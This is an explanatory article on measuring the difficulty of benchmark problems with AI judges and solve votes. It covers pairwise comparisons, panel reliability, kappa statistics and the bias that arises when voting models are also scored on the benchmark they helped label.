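If a model orders problems better than it labels them, a builder can ask it for a score and set the boundaries afterwards. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Data Difficulty* to select training problems for coding models. GPT-4o rated each problem from 1 to 5 on five aspects, and the researchers took a weighted average, with algorithmic thinking counting for 45%, implementation for 35% and the other three aspects together for 20%. They did this three times per problem and averaged the scores.

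To set the boundaries between easy, medium and hard, they had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt a sample of LiveCodeBench problems four times each, and grouped the problems by its success rate. They then chose cut-offs for GPT-4o's scores that produced bands of the same sizes. Problems scoring below 2.5 were labelled easy and those above 2.75 hard.

A further result suggests that the matching bands contain many of the same problems, which their similar sizes alone don't guarantee. About 40% of the problems were easy for Qwen. Removing every problem below 2.5 discarded 30% of all problems, including more than 65% of the easy ones. So at least 26 of every 30 discarded problems were easy for Qwen, compared with 12 if problems had been discarded at random.

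This result is much better than GPT-4o's on LeetCode's labels, although the two tests differ in too many ways to say why. Labels near the boundaries can still change easily, because the medium band is only 0.25 points wide. If GPT-4o changes its rating of algorithmic thinking by one point in one of its three assessments, the final score moves by 0.15.

### Asking which of two problems is harder

Another way to avoid the scale is to show a model two problems and ask which is harder. The answer then doesn't depend on what "hard" means on a particular benchmark. People seem to be better at comparing than at rating. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites research in which comparisons by human annotators measured qualities of texts more reliably than direct ratings by experts.

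The simplest way to turn comparisons into scores is to count how often each problem is judged harder. But this gives a problem judged harder than eight very easy ones the same score as a problem judged harder than eight difficult ones, when the second should score higher. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of how to combine comparisons from several AI judges, notes that simple counts can also produce incoherent rankings.

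The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each problem i a score βᵢ and assumes that

P(i is judged harder than j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Two problems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a problem's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A program then looks for the scores that make the observed results most likely. Because it fits all the scores together, a win against a difficult problem counts for more than a win against an easy one.

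Comparing every pair is impractical for a large benchmark. A benchmark with n problems has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 1.4 million for the 1,687 problems of *FullStack Bench*. A small share of them is enough. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 1,876 algebra problems from mathematics competitions. Using 36 comparisons per problem gave nearly the same scores as using 200, and required 33,768 comparisons in total instead of the 1.76 million needed to compare every pair. At the same rate, *FullStack Bench* would need about 30,000.

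OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the pairs and were told not to solve the problems. The table shows how the resulting scores correlate with other measures of difficulty. In both columns, the last two rows compare the scores with o3's direct labels and o3's failures.

| Compared with | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty labels, algebra | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Human results, 787 reading questions | 0.48 | 0.53 |
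| Human results, 34 entrance-exam maths questions | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Direct labels from o3, algebra | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Whether o3 failed the problem, algebra | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The 0.80 and 0.82 are the most impressive figures, but some of the "human" labels behind them came from GPT-4o, which had extrapolated from expert ratings of other competitions. Agreement with people's actual results was much weaker.

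Ballon and colleagues also tested how mistakes by the judge affect the results. Reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the correlation with the original scores by less than 6%, while corrupting 10% of the direct labels did more damage. But each problem's score is based on 36 comparisons, whereas its direct label is a single answer. Averaging many direct labels per problem would also have protected against random mistakes.

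It is less clear whether comparisons are more accurate than direct labels. On the algebra problems the two largely agree, but Ballon and colleagues don't report how well the direct labels match the human ones. Given o3's correlations of 0.80 and 0.91, the correlation between its direct labels and the human ones could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.98. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* notes that studies of comparisons often lack a proper baseline of direct ratings. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment on 658 reading questions that included both, and concludes that comparisons can improve the ranking where direct scoring works poorly.

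When a model compares two problems, its answer can depend on which one comes first. In the medical study, Xiong and colleagues had seven open-weight models judge 1,200 pairs from each exam in both orders. Without the written guide, the models gave the same verdict both times on 63% to 85% of the pairs. Their accuracy was 52% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of queries.

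Pairwise comparisons rank the problems by difficulty, but the benchmark's builder still has to decide how many to label easy, medium and hard. *SynthRL* (2025), a project on training models to reason about images, used Bradley-Terry scores to divide its benchmarks into these three subsets.

The last row of the algebra table matters most for a benchmark of AI models. The problems that o3 and Gemini got wrong were not necessarily the ones they had judged hardest, and o3's failures correlated at only 0.24 with its own comparisons and 0.22 with Gemini's. Because o3 solved 83.5% of the problems, it had few failures, which limits how high these correlations could go. Even so, a hard band based on these judgments would include many problems that the models can solve and miss some that they can't.

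## How far a panel's vote can be trusted

A benchmark builder needs a vote's labels to be repeatable, meaning that a second vote on the same problems would give the same labels, and accurate, meaning that the problems labelled hard really are hard. Labels can easily be repeatable but inaccurate, as when a judge labels every problem easy in every vote.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on question answering, with several runs on each of 200 questions. On the hard questions, there were 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently from run to run, and in 52 of them it was consistently wrong. Some of this follows from the definition of "hard", which was an average success rate below 40%, but a consistent answer to these questions was still no sign of a correct one.

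### Would a second vote give the same labels?

A solve vote depends partly on luck, because a model that solves an item once may fail it on the next attempt. Suppose that six models each solve an item with probability p, independently of each other. The rule is the one from *FullStack Bench*, where five or six successes make an item easy and two to four make it medium. Items with one success or none count as hard here, which fills the gap in the written rule. The chance of exactly k successes is

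C(6, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ

If each model succeeds with probability p = 0.75, all six succeed 17.8% of the time and exactly five succeed 35.6% of the time. The item is therefore labelled easy in 53% of votes, medium in 46% and hard in fewer than 1%. Two separate votes give it different labels about half the time.

| Each model's chance of solving the item | Easy | Medium | Hard | Two votes disagree |
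|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| 90% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| 75% | 53% | 46% | <1% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 78% | 11% | 37% |
| 25% | <1% | 46% | 53% | 50% |

The item at 75% is unstable because it averages 4.5 successes, halfway between the highest count labelled medium (4) and the lowest labelled easy (5). Using models of different strengths doesn't remove the problem. If four models always solve an item, one never does and one succeeds half the time, the average is still 4.5 and the item is equally likely to be labelled medium or easy.

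The number of labels that would change in a second vote depends on how many items are close to a boundary between two difficulty labels. If each model always solves or always fails most items, most labels will stay the same.

Running the models at temperature 0 removes much of the random variation in their results, but it doesn't show how reliably a model solves an item. A model that would solve an item in three out of four ordinary attempts gets the same result nearly every time at temperature 0, so the builder can't see that the model's ordinary attempts would have mixed results.

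Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) used a ChatGPT model at temperature 0 to review the difficulty of 106 programming exam problems. The sample included 13 groups of problems with identical statements and reference code. In five of these groups, the model's overall difficulty labels differed by one level. One apparent cause was that it was inconsistent in how it counted the computation needed for arithmetic on very large numbers. Thirteen groups are too few for a precise error rate, but they are direct evidence that opinion votes on programming problems can change even when the problem stays the same.

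### What repeated attempts would gain

The obvious remedy is to let each model try every problem several times. There are at least two ways to count the results, and they can lead to different labels.

One way to make the panel's vote more consistent is to run each model several times and count its vote as a success if it solves the item in most attempts. For the item at 75%, the chance of an easy label rises from 53% to 76% with three attempts per model and 88% with five. The chance that two panel votes disagree falls from 50% to 36% with three attempts and 21% with five.

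The other way is to pool all the attempts and label an item easy if at least five sixths of them succeed, the same proportion as five models out of six. With five attempts per model, the same item is easy in only 20% of votes and medium in the other 80%. With ten attempts per model, it is medium in 91% of votes, and two votes disagree 16% of the time.

Both methods make the label more repeatable, but they give opposite answers. Under the first rule, "easy" means that at least five models each solve the item in more than half of their attempts. Under the second, it means that the panel's average success rate is high. Either definition is reasonable, but a benchmark builder who runs each model several times has to say which one the label uses.

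Repetition is also expensive. Running six models once on each of the 3,374 items in *FullStack Bench* takes 20,244 attempts, and running them five times takes 101,220. A builder could save money by repeating only the items whose first count was next to a boundary (one, two, four or five successes). This would catch most of the unstable items, but it would miss an item like the one above in the 18% of cases where all six models happen to solve it.

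### When a majority is better than its members

The usual argument that a panel is more accurate than one judge comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

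If each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the judges err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows and approaches 100%. For three judges who are each right 60% of the time, it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. It is 68.3% for five such judges and 73.3% for nine.

By the same formula, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if p is below one half. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, GPT-4o recognised only 5.45% of LeetCode's hard problems as hard. Three independent judges with that success rate would label 0.9% of the hard problems correctly by majority vote. GPT-4o called 83.4% of them easy, and three such judges would do so by majority on 93%. Voting removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but a mistake becomes more common when most judges share it.

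Difficulty labels usually have three levels, so a judge can be right less than half the time and still be useful, as long as it gives the correct label most often. If independent judges call a hard problem hard 45% of the time, medium 30% and easy 25%, a large enough panel will nearly always give "hard" the most votes. GPT-4o did not meet even this weaker condition on the hard LeetCode problems.

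The theorem doesn't directly apply to a solve vote, because the models attempt the item rather than judge it. If "easy" only means that five or six particular models solved the item, only luck or faulty tests can make the label wrong. But benchmark users normally take the label to mean that the item will be easy for other models too, so it matters whether the panel's weaknesses are typical.

*PerfArena* gives a small example of a weakness that the models on a panel could share. Its two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, had only 24% and 43% of their solutions accepted on number theory problems, and the other eleven models all did better. A panel of models like these two would label number theory hard for everyone. The paper treats the weakness as an observation, not an established result, because it tested only three number theory problems, each in seven languages.

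### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. AI models learn from overlapping data and often go through similar training, so several of them may misjudge the same item for the same reason. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much this costs. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that the judges always err together, the panel carries about as much information as

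n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

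On the first set of sentences, the panel's majority vote did no better than the best single judge, which scored 71.8%. On a second set, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. A panel can still be useful, because a builder needs correct answers to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel was a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

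More capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors could come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would make all three judges appear wrong when they were right. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much in either study.

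Some evidence is more encouraging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check whether research reports and the logs of coding agents met specific requirements. The errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding logs. That still appears to be more than chance, because if each judge erred independently on a tenth of the items, their errors would overlap by 5% to 10%, depending on the measure.

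A panel can also help when its members err in opposite directions. In *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined four small models to find topics in writing about eating disorders. Some of the models missed many real mentions and others gave many false positives, but the combination was more accurate than any single model. The method collected the positive answers from all the models and then removed the doubtful ones using a relevance score, rather than taking a plain majority vote.

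In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) simulated majority votes on how plausible an event is, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. They found that the majority vote did worse than the panel's best member. The simulation used the 30 sentences meant to be somewhat implausible, the category on which people's ratings varied most.

| Judges | Individual accuracy | Best judge | Majority vote | Error correlation |
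|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 stronger configurations | 43–57% | 57% | 48% | 0.49 |
| 5 weaker configurations | 23–47% | 47% | 33% | 0.28 |

The eleven judges were only six models, most of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, so some overlap in their errors is unsurprising. All eleven got the same five of the 30 sentences wrong, and no voting rule could have corrected those. Baghel and colleagues blame the shared errors for the majority's poor results, but the judges' low individual accuracy matters at least as much. Judges who are right about half the time gain nothing from a majority vote, even if their errors are independent. For the weaker group, independence would probably have made the result worse, because a majority of five independent judges who are each right 35% of the time, the middle of that group's range, would be right only 24% of the time.

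One judge can decide most of a panel's votes, and neither the formula nor the correlation shows which judge it is. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) originally used three models to check the quality of questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and kept a question only if all three approved. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the last 36%. The two lenient judges together rejected at most 9%, so the panel's decision must have matched the strict judge's on at least 91% of questions.

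Switching to a majority vote would have created a different problem, because the two lenient judges would together have approved at least 91% of the questions. The builders replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects. All the competent candidates caught every defect and disagreed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting.

The *STRIVE* and OpenTWBench panels judged plausibility and question quality, not the difficulty of code, and the other studies of shared errors did not cover difficulty either. But a panel of difficulty judges could fail in the same ways. If one model labels nearly every problem easy and another labels nearly every problem hard, the median of three votes is almost always the third model's label. Publishing how often each judge uses each label would reveal this.

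### Measuring agreement properly

Agreement between judges is easy to overstate, because judges who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several judges. Suppose that n judges each label N items, and that nᵢⱼ of them give item i the label j. The share of pairs of judges who agree on item i is

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Let P be the average of Pᵢ over all the items. If pⱼ is the share of all votes that went to label j, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², and

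κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. The table shows three judges' votes on five problems from each of two imaginary benchmarks.

| Problem | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy, easy, easy | easy, easy, easy |
| 2 | easy, easy, easy | easy, easy, easy |
| 3 | easy, easy, medium | easy, easy, easy |
| 4 | medium, medium, hard | easy, easy, medium |
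| 5 | hard, hard, hard | easy, easy, hard |

On both benchmarks, the judges are unanimous on three problems and split two to one on the other two. A unanimous problem has Pᵢ = 1 and a split one has Pᵢ = 1/3, so P is 0.73 for both. On benchmark A, the 15 votes are 8 easy, 3 medium and 4 hard. Chance agreement is (8² + 3² + 4²) / 15² = 0.40, and kappa is 0.56. On benchmark B, 13 of the 15 votes are easy, which raises chance agreement to 0.76 and lowers kappa to −0.11. No two judges on benchmark B rate the same problem harder than easy.

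Real panels show the same effect. In *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three models checked whether responses met requirements such as keeping a certain tone. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of the requirements, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because the great majority of requirements passed whichever model was judging. Those kappas imply a pass rate of roughly 93%, and two judges passing requirements at random at that rate would agree 87% of the time.

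In *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models sorted 74 exam questions into categories. They agreed on only 67.6% of the questions, but their kappa was 0.51, almost the same as the lowest value in the other study. Reporting raw agreement alone could make the other study's panel look far more reliable than this one.

Judges that agree only moderately on single items can still be good enough for some purposes. In Xu and colleagues' study, the judges ranked the 14 tested models almost identically, although a model's score varied by about seven points depending on the judge. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts. Likewise, the average score on a large difficulty band can be reliable despite some random mislabelling, but the label on any one problem is much less reliable.

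Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, although confusing easy with medium is a smaller mistake than confusing easy with hard. Weighted kappa, which Xiong and colleagues used for the medical exams, gives each pair of labels a penalty based on how far apart they are:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With three levels, the simplest form of weighted kappa gives a mismatch between neighbouring labels a penalty of 0.5 and a mismatch between easy and hard a penalty of 1. Suppose two votes on ten problems each produce four easy labels, three medium and three hard, and the votes match on eight of the problems. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 whichever labels the two mismatches involve. Weighted kappa is 0.78 if both mismatches are between easy and medium, and 0.56 if both are between easy and hard.

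The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Squaring the distance reduces the penalty for disagreeing by one label to 0.25, and the same two results become 0.86 and 0.42. In Baghel and colleagues' study, eight people rated plausibility on a four-step scale, and the same ratings gave an average agreement of 0.53 by ordinary kappa and 0.81 by weighted kappa. A published kappa therefore means little unless the builder says which kind it is.

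Kappa can also measure repeatability, by treating several runs of one model as separate judges. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had each model grade answers to 30 questions three times, which gave a kappa of 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) found that GPT-4's labels were more consistent than the later GPT-4o's across five runs of a text-labelling task.

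A high kappa isn't evidence of accuracy, because models that share a mistake, such as confusing length with complexity, can agree just as closely as models that are right. The highest kappa in any of these studies, 0.971, comes from *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), in which five models from five companies sorted 44 decision scenarios into levels of complexity. The paper says this establishes consistency but not correctness, because there were no human ratings to compare the models' labels with.

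### How many votes are worth collecting

Extra votes from the same judge soon stop helping. Peng and colleagues asked each of six models to repeat its verdicts and took its majority verdict. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes, and the errors that remained after that were mostly ones the judge made every time. The improvement was larger for coding logs than for research reports.

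Adding different judges also helps only up to a limit. Under the formula for correlated errors, a panel of any size is no more reliable than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors.

| Number of judges | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.39 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

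The first column uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each). The middle column is close to Kohli's panel, where the first five of the nine judges supplied 90% of the panel's information. The last column uses the correlation among the three leading models.

Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent opinions but does not always improve decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the others.

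Three to five votes is therefore a sensible starting point for an opinion vote, although none of these studies tested this on difficulty labels. That is too few for borderline items in a solve vote. In the pooled count described earlier, going from five attempts per model to ten still halved the chance that two votes would disagree, from 32% to 16%.

Beyond that point, a builder would probably learn more from a small set of items whose difficulty is already known. These items can reveal a mistake that every judge on the panel makes, which extra votes from the same judges cannot. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between voting rules.

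## When the voting models are also being ranked

Many benchmarks that use a solve vote also include the voting models in their results. Each voter's successes then affect both which items are labelled hard and the voter's score on those items. An item is less likely to be labelled hard if a voter solves it, so the hard items include more of that voter's failures than they should.

### Six voters and one equally good outsider

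Suppose that seven models each solve every item with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Six of them vote on difficulty, and the seventh does not. Under the *FullStack Bench* rule, an item is easy if five or six of the voting models solve it, medium if two to four do, and hard if one does. The models' scores come from the same run as the votes.

The models are equally good and the items equally difficult, so every model should score about 50% in every band. The outside model does because the labels don't depend on its results, but the panel members' scores differ between bands. Six voters can produce 64 equally likely patterns of success and failure. Six of these have five successes and one has six, so an easy item averages (6 × 5 + 1 × 6) / 7 = 5.14 successes, and the average panel member solves 5.14 / 6 = 86% of the easy band. A hard item has one success among six voters, so the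 average panel member solves 1 / 6 = 17% of the hard band.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average panel member | 86% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Outside model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone reading these scores would think that the outside model was careless on simple problems and brilliant on difficult ones.

The 17% has nothing to do with how good the models are. If the hard band has H items and each has exactly one success, the panel has H successes there in total. With s₁ to s₆ as the shares of the band that the six members solve,

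s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆ = H / H = 100%

and the average is always one sixth. If every member improved, some items would move to the medium band, but the scores on the items left in the hard band would still add up to 100%. A member can therefore score higher on hard items only if the others score lower. By the same reasoning, the panel's average must be between 83% and 100% on easy items and between 33% and 67% on medium ones. An outside model can score anything from 0% to 100% in any band.

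The thought experiment is an extreme case, because the items are all equally difficult and the labels depend only on luck. If each model instead has a 90% chance of solving half of the items and a 10% chance of solving the rest, panel members average 93% on easy items, slightly above the outside model's 90%. On hard items, the members still average 17%, but the outside model now scores only 10%. Members have the advantage here because the rule keeps items that no voter solved out of the hard band. If the builder counts those items as hard too, the members' average falls to 7%, and membership is a disadvantage again.

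All six voting models in *FullStack Bench* are among the 27 it tests. If the votes and the scores come from the same run, the six must average at least 83% on the easy items and at most 17% on the hard ones. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which voted, and StarCoder2-15B, which didn't, both solved about 42% of the whole benchmark. Any difference between their scores on the easy or hard items could come from the vote rather than from skill. *FullStack Bench* shows scores by difficulty only in a chart and doesn't mention correcting for this effect.

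### Five tiers for repairing GPU programs

*CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent coding benchmark, reports enough detail to show the effect in real results. It tests whether models can repair broken programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips. A model has up to five attempts and sees the errors from earlier ones. It has to make the program work without making it too slow.

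Six of the seven tested models voted on the difficulty tiers. The seventh, MiniMax-M2.7, joined the evaluation late and had no vote. The first tier contains items that all six voters solved in an average of two attempts or fewer. The second tier, for items that all six solved but needed more attempts on average, was empty. The table shows the share of items in each remaining tier that each model solved.

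| Model | All six solved it (12 items) | Three to five did (48) | One or two did (57) | None did (91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 100% | 89.6% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 72.9% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 68.8% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 56.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 100% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (no vote) | 50.0% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 0% |

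For the six voters, every figure in the first and last columns follows from the definitions, as Li and colleagues note for the zeros. Only MiniMax's scores in those columns are findings, since it could have failed all of the first 12 items or solved some of the last 91. Those 91 may still be solvable, because the benchmark was meant to include only items that at least one model had repaired correctly, and a correct repair doesn't count if it makes the program too slow.

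GLM-4.7 and MiniMax make a good comparison because they are about equally strong, solving 31 and 27 of the 208 items respectively. GLM, one of the voters, solved every item in the easiest tier, while MiniMax solved half. In the tier of items that one or two voters solved, MiniMax solved three and GLM solved none. The numbers are small, but they match the thought experiment, in which the voter looks better on easy items and worse on hard ones.

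GPT-5.4's results look stranger. It scored slightly higher on items that one or two voters solved than on items that three to five solved, then fell from 94.7% to zero on items that no voter solved. The published percentages help explain why. They correspond to 80 successes on the 57 items in the tier with one or two solvers, so 23 items had two solvers and 34 had one. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 57, so it was the only solver of 31 to 34 of them. Without GPT-5.4's vote, more than half of this tier would have been in the unsolved tier.

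If GPT-5.4's vote is excluded, the unsolved tier grows from 91 items to between 122 and 125, and GPT-5.4 solves 25% to 27% of them instead of none. Its 0% in the table therefore leaves out more than 30 programs that it repaired and the other five voters couldn't.

### Removing items also changes the total

Difficulty labels can distort the scores within each difficulty band without affecting the total, because every item counts once whatever its label. In the thought experiment, panel members' gains on easy items exactly offset their losses elsewhere, so their total is still 50%. Someone who distrusts the labels can use the overall score.

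Filtering removes that option. Suppose the builder in the thought experiment drops the easy items, as Zhu and colleagues did with their questions about images. A panel member succeeds in 32 of the 64 equally likely patterns, and six of those 32 are easy. Removing the seven easy patterns leaves it with 26 successes in 57, or 46%, while the outside model still scores 50%. *FullStack Bench* also has this problem if its builders removed the items that all six voters solved.

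Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a coding benchmark of 225 exercises on which a model that fails gets a second attempt after seeing the test errors. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the exercises are those that three or fewer of seven top coding models had solved. The seven models could therefore average at most 3/7, or 43%, on the results used for the selection, while models released later had no such limit. The seven models' average in published scores can be higher than 43% if the selection counted only first attempts.

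Filtering can also reward a model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, discuss benchmarks made from the items that a particular model gets wrong. A new model can beat that model without making fewer mistakes overall, because the benchmark leaves out the items that only the new model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could even do this deliberately, by avoiding the data that the filtering model learned from. They also point out that any model with some errors would score zero on a benchmark made up entirely of the items it gets wrong.

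### What a vote cost the models in a quiz about Taiwan

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on OpenTWBench's quiz about everyday life in Taiwan, where the arithmetic is the same as for a coding test. Seven models answered 2,665 questions, and the builders published the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. They then repeated the selection with one model left out, keeping the questions that at least one of the other six got wrong, and tested the left-out model on those.

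These results show exactly what a model's own vote costs it. Let n be the number of questions that at least one other model got wrong. The published quiz contains those n questions plus the ones that only this model got wrong. The model earns nothing on the extra questions, so its number of correct answers is the same either way, and

score with its vote = score without its vote × n / 1,696

The fraction n / 1,696 is the share of the published questions that some other model also failed. Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.9% on the 1,505 questions selected without it, and its published score is 52.9% × 1,505 / 1,696 = 46.9%. For Mistral Large, the same calculation gives 75.4% × 1,679 / 1,696 = 74.6%. The formula also reproduces the other four scores in the table.

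| Model | All 2,665 questions | Selected without its vote | Selected with its vote | Questions only it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

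Voting lowered Llama's score by six points and Mistral's by less than one. The last column adds up to 495, so at least 29% of the published questions were included because a single model got them wrong. The seventh voter, Llama 3.1 405B, is missing from the published tables and may have added more such questions. The score of gpt-oss-120b is hard to interpret for another reason. That model wrote the first drafts of the questions, and the leaderboard marks its score as having an advantage.

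Huang and colleagues defend the selection as "a lens, not a distortion", provided that someone checks it. Their two main reasons are that the left-out models in the middle of the field scored within three points of the other six models' average, and that the ranking of the left-out models matched the ranking on the full set "everywhere".

The second claim is almost right. Nemotron is ahead of Gemma 3 on the full set, 70.9% to 70.1%, but behind it in the left-out results, 56.1% to 56.3%. This swap matters little in itself, because both gaps are small and each left-out model faced slightly different questions. The broad order is the same in both sets of results.

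The small gaps don't rule out bias, because bias in how the questions were selected can itself produce a gap near zero. On the full set, Llama 3.3 70B was about eight points behind the average of the other six models. On the questions selected without its vote, it was only 1.8 points behind. The gap shrank because this selection included every question that only one of the other six had failed, but no longer did the same for questions that only Llama had failed. This put the other six at a disadvantage.

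It also means little that the voters keep their order on the published quiz, because this kind of filter can't change it. Each voter answered all 969 discarded questions correctly, so each lost exactly 969 correct answers. The filter could, however, distort a comparison between a voter and a model that didn't vote.

Huang and colleagues tested one model that hadn't voted, Qwen3.8-27B. It scored 72.0% on the full set, 1.9 points behind Gemma 4, but both models scored 59.0% on the published quiz. Huang and colleagues call this a dead tie and say that the ranking survived exactly, but Gemma 4 lost its lead. Every voter, including Gemma 4, had answered all of the discarded questions correctly, while Qwen had missed about 50 of them. Leaving out Gemma 4's vote would also remove the 63 questions that Gemma 4 alone among the voters had failed. Gemma 4 would lose no correct answers, but Qwen would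 lose one for each of those questions that it got right, so Gemma 4 would be ahead again.

The selection also went out of date quickly. Its builders wanted models to score around a typical pass mark, and the seven voters scored between 46.9% and 74.6% when the selection was fixed on August 24, 2026. Huang and colleagues say that this range held for about six weeks. By October 14, only 29 of the 108 models on the leaderboard were inside the range, while 22 were above it, and the best scored 91.6%. The questions are still useful because they separate strong models from weak ones, but a statement of their difficulty needs a date and a list of the models it is based on. The builders published each question's difficulty data so that others can make a new selection with a newer panel.

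### Relatives of the voters

A model that didn't vote can still be affected if it is closely related to one that did. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four collections of questions about English text. They chose one model as the filter and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of each question. They removed questions as too easy if most of the classifiers answered them correctly, and repeated the process until each round removed few questions. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

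Even when the filter and the tested model shared a name, they were separate copies that the researchers had trained for the task from the same pretrained model. Even so, no model rose in the ranking when its own base model had done the filtering, and in almost every case it fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

Strong filters also reordered models unrelated to the filter. Some of this was probably noise, because on two of the four collections the strongest filters lowered every model's score to 35–45%, where a few lucky answers could change the ranking. But noise should move models up as often as down, so it can't explain why models that shared a base with the filter moved only down.

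Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in questions that people had written to fool a particular model. In one such collection, two rounds of questions targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on both, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is thinner because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

These models were small by current standards, and each had extra training for the task it was tested on, so the effect may differ in size for a panel of modern chatbots. It probably goes in the same direction, since newer models also share mistakes. In *FullStack Bench*, 16 of the tested models that didn't vote come from a company that made one of the voters. They include the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, whose 7B version was on the panel. Counting these models as outsiders would understate how much the panel and the ranking overlap.

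### What a builder can do about it

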